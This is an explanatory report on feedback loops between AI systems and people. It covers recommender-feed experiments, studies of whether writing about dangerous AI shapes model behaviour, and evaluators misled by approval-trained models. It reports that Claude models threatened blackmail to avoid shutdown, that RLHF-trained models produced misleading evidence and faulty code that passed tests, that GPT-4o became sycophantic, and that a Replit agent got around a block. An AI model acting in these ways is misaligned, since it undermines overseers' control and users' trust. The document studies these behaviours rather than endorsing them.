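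Path-specific objectives and penalties for shifts also need a baseline, which the team that runs the system will often choose. Suppose the team running Ruth's feed compares each month's feed with the previous month's and starts a new budget each time. A shift of 5 points a month would stay within both limits, yet add up to 60 points over a year. If the team compared every feed with January's, it would notice the total. But it would then have to estimate what Ruth would want if she had kept seeing January's feed all year. A team whose bonuses depend on watch time has a reason to prefer an estimate that makes its influence look small.

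## Do recommender systems and chatbots change their users?

Real users may be harder to influence than simulated ones. The claim that a system changed its users could also mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is very different.

The attitude claim is that what a system shows people changes their opinions or feelings. It would be true of Ruth if the talk shows in her feed made her distrust a politician.

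The preference claim is that a system changes the preferences its developers train it to satisfy. The feed's objective is watch time, so these preferences include Ruth's taste for talk shows but not her opinion of the politician.

The incentive claim is that a system changes those preferences because its objective rewards the change. A feed might change Ruth's tastes by accident, so the claim holds only if the feed favoured talk shows partly because viewers who acquire a taste for them watch more later.

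### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, while the algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end. Before the study, 1,206 of those surveyed had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and off in the second.

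Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved their views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If such views follow a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 55th percentile. For example, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

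Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though this comparison had three times as many people. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. People switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, and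 these feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end of the study, so the 60% figure is uncertain.

The researchers switched the algorithm on for an unusual group of people. X used the algorithmic feed by default, so the quarter of participants who began on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits. Someone who has turned off an algorithm may care more about controlling what she reads, and may react differently when it comes back on. The asymmetry might therefore come partly from differences between the two groups.

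The effect's conservative direction is also specific to X in 2023. Democrats' views hardly changed, and an algorithm that promoted different posts might have influenced different people.

### Why switching off can miss a lasting effect

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. This changed how much political content they saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Related experiments showed users fewer reshared posts, political ads or posts from like-minded sources. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that most of what active American adult users see on Facebook comes from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and that the experiment substantially reduced this content.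 *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of all these experiments as robust nulls.

Each experiment took something away from people who already used the platform. Suppose an algorithm moves a user's opinion from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale by leading her to follow five new accounts. Researchers who switch the algorithm on for new users will find a 5-point effect, but those who switch it off for established users will find none, because established users still follow the five accounts and their opinions stay at 55.

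Gauthier and colleagues point out that experiments in which people left Facebook altogether did have political effects. Deactivating it in 2018 reduced polarisation. This fits their explanation, because people who leave a platform stop seeing the accounts they follow there. But they also stop seeing friends' posts and spending time reading them, among many other changes, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the accounts.

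The Meta results could therefore mean either that the algorithm never influenced anyone or that its influence lasted. To find out which, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for people who had not used it.

### Changing what the feed contains

Other experiments left the algorithm on and changed which posts people saw. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, it moved these posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

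People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week feeling 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The confidence intervals nearly reach zero, but the two experiments found similar effects in opposite directions, which is reassuring. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

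Demoting hostile posts had an effect here, whereas switching off X's algorithm did not. One likely reason is that the extension demoted these posts even when they came from accounts the user followed, while a chronological feed still shows them. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it could not measure whether the warmer feelings lasted.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test on 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. Their browser extension reordered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X using one of five alternative rankings. One promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible outlets of varied political leanings. Taken together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed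 by about 1.5 degrees.

This result could be a false positive, since the researchers tested ten main outcomes and polarisation passed only the usual 5% threshold. If no effects were real and the tests were independent, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. However, the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary rankings on their phones, which probably weakened the effect.

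*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found less influence from video recommendations. The researchers built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, each participant watched a first video and then repeatedly chose from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four had the same political slant as the video they had just watched. For others, the four were evenly split. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their political attitudes. In the fourth experiment, showing people increasingly extreme videos had no clear effect either.

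*Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary by the University of Pennsylvania's CSSLab, which was involved in the research, reports that conservatives moved slightly to the right. The researchers' choice of first video also affected political moderates. A single video could therefore influence some people, but slanting the recommendations that followed it added little. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, so these experiments can't rule out an effect from months of viewing.

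### The case that the effects are small

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that fears about recommender systems are exaggerated. The largest overall effect on opinions was about an eighth of a standard deviation, in a self-selected group. Effects on feelings towards the parties were about 2 points out of 100. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) also cites work showing that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many had gone looking for them. No experiment found anything like Ruth's change from 5 minutes of talk shows a day to 60.

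Stray and colleagues make their effect sound larger by comparing it to two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. Polarisation there has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year, so two and a half years of growth is about 1.5 degrees, a small part of the scale used to measure it.

Small effects are also hard to detect. In a simple comparison of two groups, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, and about 21,500 in each for an effect of 0.027. Measuring people before and after the experiment reduces these numbers, but a null result from a few thousand people still rules out mainly large effects. An earlier draft of the YouTube study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), acknowledged practical limits on how small an effect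 academic experiments can detect.

Like any test on a small share of users, these experiments also do not measure how creators would respond. If a platform consistently promoted constructive posts, politicians and journalists might write more of them, and the effect would grow.

The evidence indicates that feeds can change some of their users' opinions and feelings, usually slightly, and that some of these changes may last after the feed is gone. None of these studies directly tested whether users' tastes in content had changed.

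### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms comes closer to the preference claim. In spring 2022 the platform ran a week-long campaign against late-night watching, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random group of users, the recommender raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

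About 18% of the group assigned to the campaign received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. The assigned group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night instead of going to bed. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Their feeds had changed too. Over those eight weeks, video games made up about 4.07% of their recommendations, compared with 3.92% for the other group. Anime and sport also gained share, while books, cars and farming lost share. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos already saw often. The researchers infer that the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated. The recommender learned from people watching the reminders and began to choose videos that suited them better.

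The researchers could not observe the recommender's internal updates, so this explanation is an inference. The reminders might instead have worked as advertisements that made people want more entertainment. Live-stream viewing, which the altered ranking didn't cover, stayed the same, and the changes in recommendations followed the pattern of celebrity fans' earlier viewing. Both findings count against a general advertising effect, but the researchers could not rule out advertising entirely. They also expected the recommender to learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were in the expected direction, but the differences between groups were too small to be statistically reliable.

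The researchers think the recommender discovered a taste that viewers already had. If so, the viewers' preferences need not have changed. The account-following on X is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who starts following an activist after the algorithm shows her his posts may have acquired a new taste, or she may have found an account she would have liked all along.

The experiment is good evidence that a temporary change in a feed can have lasting effects on what people watch. It also shows how an attempt to help users can fail when a system trained for engagement learns from the results. Nobody measured whether the extra viewing left people worse off.

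### AI summaries and chatbots

Language models can influence people directly by writing what they read. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested this with 2,004 people who viewed mock search pages on publicly debated issues. People who saw an AI-generated summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to the summary's position than people who saw no summary. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no such difference to intentions or policy support.

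This supports the attitude claim for a single exposure to a written answer. A conversation might have a larger effect because a chatbot can respond to objections, or a smaller one because the user can question it. A change in attitude may also be good, as when an accurate summary corrects somebody's mistake about a health risk.

Showing that chatbots change users' preferences would require a different result. Developers often train chatbots on users' approval, so the relevant preference is what kind of answer a user approves of. Someone who receives flattering replies for months might come to rate a blunt but accurate reply lower than she once would have. A survey about a public issue can't detect this, and Williams and Carroll's simulations can't show how easily real users' standards change.

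### Whether the objective rewards changing people

To study what an engagement objective favours, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing how each had been selected. The algorithm's selections contained more anger and more hostility towards the opposing political party than the newest tweets did, and made readers feel worse about that party. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

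An engagement objective can therefore favour posts that people say they don't want. This doesn't mean it rewards a system for changing people, since a hostile post may attract a reply today without making its reader more likely to reply next month. The result also suggests that Twitter hadn't thoroughly reshaped its regular users' tastes to suit its feed, because they would then probably have liked what the feed selected. Twitter might still have changed what they click on without changing what they say they want.

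If polarising posts increase engagement, people should spend less time on a platform that shows fewer of them. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2, but increased use of X by 0.32. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. These results are evidence that platforms don't need to polarise people to keep them. But they mostly concern which posts hold people's attention, while the incentive claim depends on whether people whose tastes have changed are worth more to the platform later.

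The sleep campaign doesn't establish the incentive claim either. The platform decided to promote the reminders, so the recommender did not select them for their effect on viewers. The recommender may only have used the responses to improve its predictions.

### Experiments that could settle the claims

The best test of the attitude claim would randomly assign new users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for a year. New users have not yet chosen a feed or built up a list of followed accounts, so this would avoid the main weakness of the X experiment. Researchers would then give everyone the same feed and survey them again a year later to see which effects lasted. They would need tens of thousands of people in each group to detect effects as small as those Stray and colleagues found.

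To test the preference claim, researchers would have to tell a changed taste from a newly discovered one. Suppose one group of viewers spends a year with Ruth's feed and another with a feed that never promotes talk shows. Then everyone watches the same selection of repair videos and talk shows, and afterward chooses freely from identical pages that list videos in random order. If the first group watches more talk shows only because the feed introduced them to the genre, the second group should catch up after trying it. If a large gap remains after several weeks, the feed has probably changed what people like.

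A platform could test the incentive claim with two recommenders that differ only in their objective. Both would start with the same training data and choose from the same videos, but one would maximise today's viewing and the other would maximise viewing over the next three months. Each would serve a separate random group of users and learn only from that group. The incentive claim predicts that the longer objective will change tastes more, and in directions that lead people to watch more later. If both recommenders change tastes equally, the change is probably a side effect. The platform would also have to avoid choosing between versions of the short-term recommender based on their long-term results, because Krueger and colleagues found that such selection can bring the incentive back.

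Chatbot developers could run a similar test by training one version on users' approval and another on independent judgements of accuracy and usefulness. After several months, each version's users would rate the same unlabelled answers. If the approval-trained version had led its users to prefer flattery, they would rate flattering answers higher than the other group would.

Outside researchers can reorder posts with a browser extension, but they can't retrain a platform's recommender or a company's chatbot. They therefore can't test the incentive claim on a major service without the cooperation of the company that sets the objective.

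## Does writing about AI change how AI behaves?

Chatbots may influence people through what they write. People certainly influence chatbots that way, since the training text includes novels about murderous computers, news reports of chatbots that lied, and research papers on how future systems might deceive their makers. A model that learns from such text how an AI behaves might behave the same way when used as an assistant. Journalists and researchers would then write about what it did, and developers would train the next model on their reports.

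By Merton's definition, a description of AI as dangerous is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if it was false at first. If a model deceives people because its training rewarded deception, as in Williams and Carroll's simulations, the writers who predicted the deception were right but did not cause it. Writing about dangerous AI contributes to the problem only if the model behaves worse than it would have without that writing.

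### From text to behaviour

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but has no settled character. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding answers that people approve of or that solve a problem.

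Suppose somebody tells a base model that it is an AI about to be switched off, and asks what it does. The model predicts how such a text would continue. If most AIs in its training text resist being switched off, it is likely to predict resistance. Post-training changes these tendencies, but developers can't provide examples for every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned before post-training.

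Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, called this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), he argued that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on small ones, and then persuade a large developer to try the best remedy. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

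### Four models trained on different accounts of AI

To test the idea, Tice and colleagues trained small models with 6.9 billion parameters. Four of them differed mainly in the writing about AI in their training text.

The first model learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from that text after a filter removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human beings negatively, about 9% of the pretraining text. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs facing a dilemma chose the harmful action in the third model's documents and the acceptable one in the fourth's. The synthetic documents included stories and imitations of research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters.

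The researchers then gave each model 4,174 dilemmas with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Of the dilemmas, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts about AI risk, and the synthetic documents described the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers created no documents for them.

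| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The filtered model is the best evidence about the effect of existing writing, because the text removed from its training data was real. Removing it reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, so we can't tell from this result whether fiction, safety research or ordinary news was responsible.

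The increase from 45% to 51% is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, and so would one that always chose the first option, since the researchers presented each question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text was the most likely to choose an option because of its position. The researchers did only one training run of each kind, and a second run might have differed by a few points. On the textbook questions, the documents about misaligned AI made no difference.

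The fall to 9% is much harder to attribute to chance. The fourth model did equally well on questions that matched none of the documents it had seen, though these had the same format and covered similar dangers. The researchers acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a simple test, and their models were too weak for realistic tasks.

### An awkward result

After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. The simplest version of the hypothesis predicts that the first model would do worse. When the instructions also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 21% and 34%.

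Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn what bad behaviour looks like before post-training can effectively discourage it. They cite similar findings that some exposure to toxic text during pretraining made models easier to correct later.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the result reversed when the researchers added the documents only near the end of base-model training. Models trained that way chose the misaligned action 67% to 74% of the time before post-training and about 45% afterwards, well above the baseline. Yet they were trained on less than a tenth as much synthetic text as the model that received it throughout. That model's misalignment fell sharply early in midtraining, although the share of documents about misaligned AI stayed the same. The researchers found no obvious fault in their setup and have no clear explanation.

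Most published writing about dangerous AI is probably spread throughout pretraining, as in the condition where post-training produced the better result. If developers concentrated such writing in midtraining, for example by selecting research papers for quality, the late condition would be a closer comparison.

### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither set. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

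On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On conversational tests, the two sets of documents mostly had similar effects. The model trained on documents about aligned AI did better in a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on documents about misaligned AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third model on every one of these tests. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the models, however the AIs in the documents behaved.

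In the last set of tests, the models worked on longer tasks in which they could secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

A model can therefore learn which answer to choose in a written dilemma without behaving differently in a realistic task. But OpenAI tried only one kind of document, in a fairly small quantity and at one point in training. OpenAI also left out safety training, so its result doesn't show whether good documents would make that training work better.

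### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic found a larger benefit while investigating a failure of its own models. In a fictional test scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models and others sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless he kept them running.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behaviour: safety training might have rewarded it by mistake, other training might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model relied on expectations from pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the test the model could act on its own using software tools.

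In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had shaped how the model behaved as Claude more than how it expected AIs in general to behave.

The researchers then trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behaved admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was written to resemble the test, and many were about difficult everyday conversations. The improvement persisted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

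OpenAI's documents had no such lasting effect, but the two experiments differed in several ways. Anthropic's documents described Claude's character and explained why some actions were better than others. Anthropic's later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions to maths and coding problems. Neither company tested the other's documents in its own training process, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

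### Was science fiction to blame?

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) traced Claude's behaviour to the science fiction in its training text, which goes further than the evidence. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but they did not train a model without science fiction to test this.

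The experiments suggest that the behaviour comes from pretraining in general. Pretraining text also includes crime novels, court reports and histories in which people facing ruin use a secret to save themselves. A model that treats the test as the opening of a thriller could continue it with blackmail even if its training text contained no stories about robots. In the experiment with names, the model behaved worse when it was not playing Claude, but the experiment does not show which texts it learned the worse behaviour from.

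The success of good stories also doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on conversations in which it gave users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas. This reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to about 1% across a blackmail test and two similar ones, using only 3 million tokens, but that doesn't mean bad advice had caused the blackmail.

Tice and colleagues tested thousands of older stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. On their own, these stories worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas. Long stories spend many words on plot and scenery, and the small models may not have been able to apply the stories' lessons to high-stakes decisions. Kutasov and colleagues got better results with stories that described a character's reasoning and feelings, but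 they don't know which features of the stories mattered.

### How easily later training overrides the text

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used an invented world of trading ships to study the conflict between stages of training. A model chooses a ship and crew for a trade route, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on text about dispatchers who pursue profit.

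Both models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In later cases where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The examples were consistent with either priority, so the earlier text determined which one each model followed.

The researchers next replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives equally well, so only these 164 showed which motive should take priority. This helps explain why changing so few examples had such a large effect.

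In conversation, the charter model endorsed the charter about as often as before, so developers who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

Midtraining only partly extended good behaviour to rules that the later examples left out. In one experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's rules. For the other two, midtraining on the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The benefit shrank when the midtraining text described these two rules without showing anyone following them. In another model, midtraining on the charter increased charter-following by 34 percentage points when later training used examples, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives rewards. When allowed to reason first, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose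 profit.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the effect of training on documents can also fade without conflicting examples. They trained a small model on about 3,000 documents associating AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

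These results count against relying on good documents to make AI safe, but they also make bad documents somewhat less worrying. If a few examples can weaken a motive learned from 190 million tokens, good post-training may overcome what a model learned from stories about dangerous AI. It would still have to cover the right situations, since Claude's safety training worked well in conversation but left a gap when the model could act on its own. Baines and colleagues used simpler post-training than large companies do, so they may have underestimated what midtraining can achieve in practice.

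### Should people stop writing about misalignment?

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which an AI develops goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Critics worried that such scenarios could help bring about what they describe. The group replied in 2025, before the experiments of 2026, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

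The group mainly argued that post-training influences a model's values more than pretraining does. Claude generally behaves like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be, despite all the text about hostile robots. The group instead expected that training AI systems to succeed at hard tasks would teach them to treat rules as obstacles. Its example was an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after being told not to and wrote a separate program to get around a block. The group expected this kind of training to use a growing share of computing power, but admitted that no formal argument connects a training stage's share of computing power with its influence on values.

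It also discussed an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on documents saying that Claude often cheats at tasks became more likely to cheat. Ordinary post-training sharply reduced the difference. OpenAI's results support the group's view that later training usually dominates. Tice and colleagues' results fit that view less well, because documents added late in base-model training still had an effect after post-training. However, that post-training did not target the dangers the documents described.

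A reader of the group's post objected that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about blackmail. The reader also suggested that chatbots that encourage users' delusions are imitating flatterers in literature, but training on users' approval can produce flattery even without literary flatterers to imitate.

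AI Futures Project also argued that a single scenario is a tiny part of the text that developers use, and that it may do more good than harm by making people think about the risks. This is a strong defence of any one article, but not of the whole literature, since every author could say the same. The group acknowledged that a remarkably accurate scenario might have more influence, because a later model could identify with the AI in it. One expert had told the group that reports about a named model were more concerning than writing about AI in general.

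The group also argued that if the problem proved serious, developers should change their training data instead of asking everyone to keep quiet. Turner agrees, and added a notice to his post saying he did not want people who are pessimistic about AI to stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would hardly change the training data.

Developers can try to fix the problem by removing harmful text or adding helpful text. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding documents about aligned AI worked much better than filtering. Combining the two helped slightly before post-training, but afterwards, models trained with both made misaligned choices on 16% of the article questions, compared with 13% for models trained with the added documents alone. The added documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding them only in the last 1% of base-model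 training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, so a developer could try this on an existing base model.

If filtering left a model with little information about deception, the model would also be less useful to researchers trying to prevent it. Tice and colleagues think it may still be worth removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor their models.

The better remedy depends on the kind of writing that critics want to discourage. Tice and colleagues took dilemmas from *AI 2027* and other work on AI risk, then generated documents in which an AI often considers the harmful action and rejects it. Publishing a failure can also lead developers to fix it. Anthropic published the blackmail results and changed its training, and Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 0% on the same tests. Publishing the warning may have partly prevented the behavior it described,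 though a perfect score on known tests doesn't show that the model would never behave this way elsewhere.

### Model collapse

Training on published text can create another loop, because language models now write some of that text. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can follow when each model learns from the output of earlier ones. It can happen whatever the text is about, whereas self-fulfilling misalignment depends on what the text says about AI.

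Chance is the simplest reason that text becomes more uniform when each model trains on the output of the previous one. Suppose an expression appears in one of every 1,000 sentences that people write. If a model reproduces this rate perfectly and generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression, which leaves the successor with no example to learn from. Over many generations, rare expressions and unusual facts disappear first.

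Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of decline in a 2024 article in *Nature*. The decline was much milder when they kept some of the original human text in each round of training, which fits Hardt's argument that human text provides a stable signal. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents also came from language models but made up only about 1% of the training text for a single generation, so the small loss of ability in that experiment is weak evidence about collapse.

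### An experiment that could settle the question

No experiment has yet removed only the writing that critics object to. Researchers could train one group of models on ordinary text, a second on the same text without fiction about dangerous AI, a third without factual writing about AI risk, and a fourth without an equal amount of unrelated text. The fourth group would show whether removing that much text changes behaviour by itself. A fifth group, trained without stories about human blackmail and betrayal, would test whether models learn such behaviour from accounts of people.

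Each group would need several training runs, because researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of the text from chance with only one. All the models would go through the same modern post-training, including safety training that deliberately left out some situations. The researchers would then give them realistic tasks unlike anything in the documents and check whether the models recognised the tasks as tests.

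If Turner's hypothesis is right, models trained on data without writing about dangerous AI should behave better than other models, especially in situations that safety training didn't cover. If the AI Futures Project is right, the differences should mostly disappear after post-training, and any remaining misbehaviour should depend on what post-training rewarded.

Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models costs about $35,000, so five runs for each of the first four groups would cost about $700,000. However, models of that size can't do realistic tasks, and training larger ones from scratch costs far more. A cheaper study could add or remove text only in midtraining. But text added late affects a base model much more strongly than the same text spread throughout its training, so the study would probably exaggerate the influence of ordinary published writing.

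Even the full experiment would test only how text affects models. To test the whole loop, researchers would also have to compare later models trained with and without the reports that people wrote about earlier ones.

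## Are the people who set objectives changed by the machine?

The cybernetic view differs most from the others in claiming that a machine can change its own designer, who then chooses a different objective. This could happen to the team behind Ruth's feed in four ways. Most of what the team knows about viewers comes from data that the feed helped to produce. Team members judge the feed's choices every week and may come to expect less of those choices. Their pay and promotions depend on watch time. They may also use today's models to build and grade the next version of the feed.

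### Learning and capture

When a designer gives up a bad objective after seeing its results, the machine has changed her too, and for the better. So when a team revises its objective, that doesn't show that anything went wrong.

Suppose a survey reveals that viewers regret their long evenings of watching, and Ruth's team gives watch time less weight. The team has learned something, and it would have made the same change in January if it had seen the survey then. If the team instead cancels the survey because nobody sees why regret matters if people keep watching, that is capture, because the machine's success has changed the standard the team would have used to criticise it. A team that still cares about regret but says nothing because its bonuses depend on minutes watched is under pressure but not captured.

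Standards can also change for good reasons. A team that had never thought about children might see what the feed shows them at midnight and decide that children's sleep matters more than watch time. The feed looks worse by this new standard, and the reason for adopting it doesn't depend on the feed's success. Capture should mostly move standards towards what the machine already does, whereas learning can move them either way, so the direction of a change is a useful clue to which of the two caused it, though not proof.

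### Approval without accuracy

Developers often judge a language model by whether people approve of its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works after a model has been trained to win approval. The models either answered questions about a long passage and argued for their answers, or wrote short programs. The researchers, who knew which outputs were correct, hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students to judge them, and paid more for correct judgements. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

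After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points. In one version of the question task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

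A developer who looked only at approval would think the model had improved. But nothing suggests that the evaluators' standard changed, since they were still trying to find the right answer. The researchers also did not follow them over time, so the result means that the outputs became harder to judge, not that the evaluators became worse at judging. The models were small, and when training them to write programs, the researchers used passing two easy tests as a stand-in for human approval. The experiment shows that designers can receive misleading data while their own goals stay the same, as Sargent's learning government did.

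OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

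Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

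In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to add evaluations for sycophancy. It still described user ratings as an often useful reward.

This looks like learning. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could judge the update by a standard it had set beforehand. The expert testers knew the spec well.

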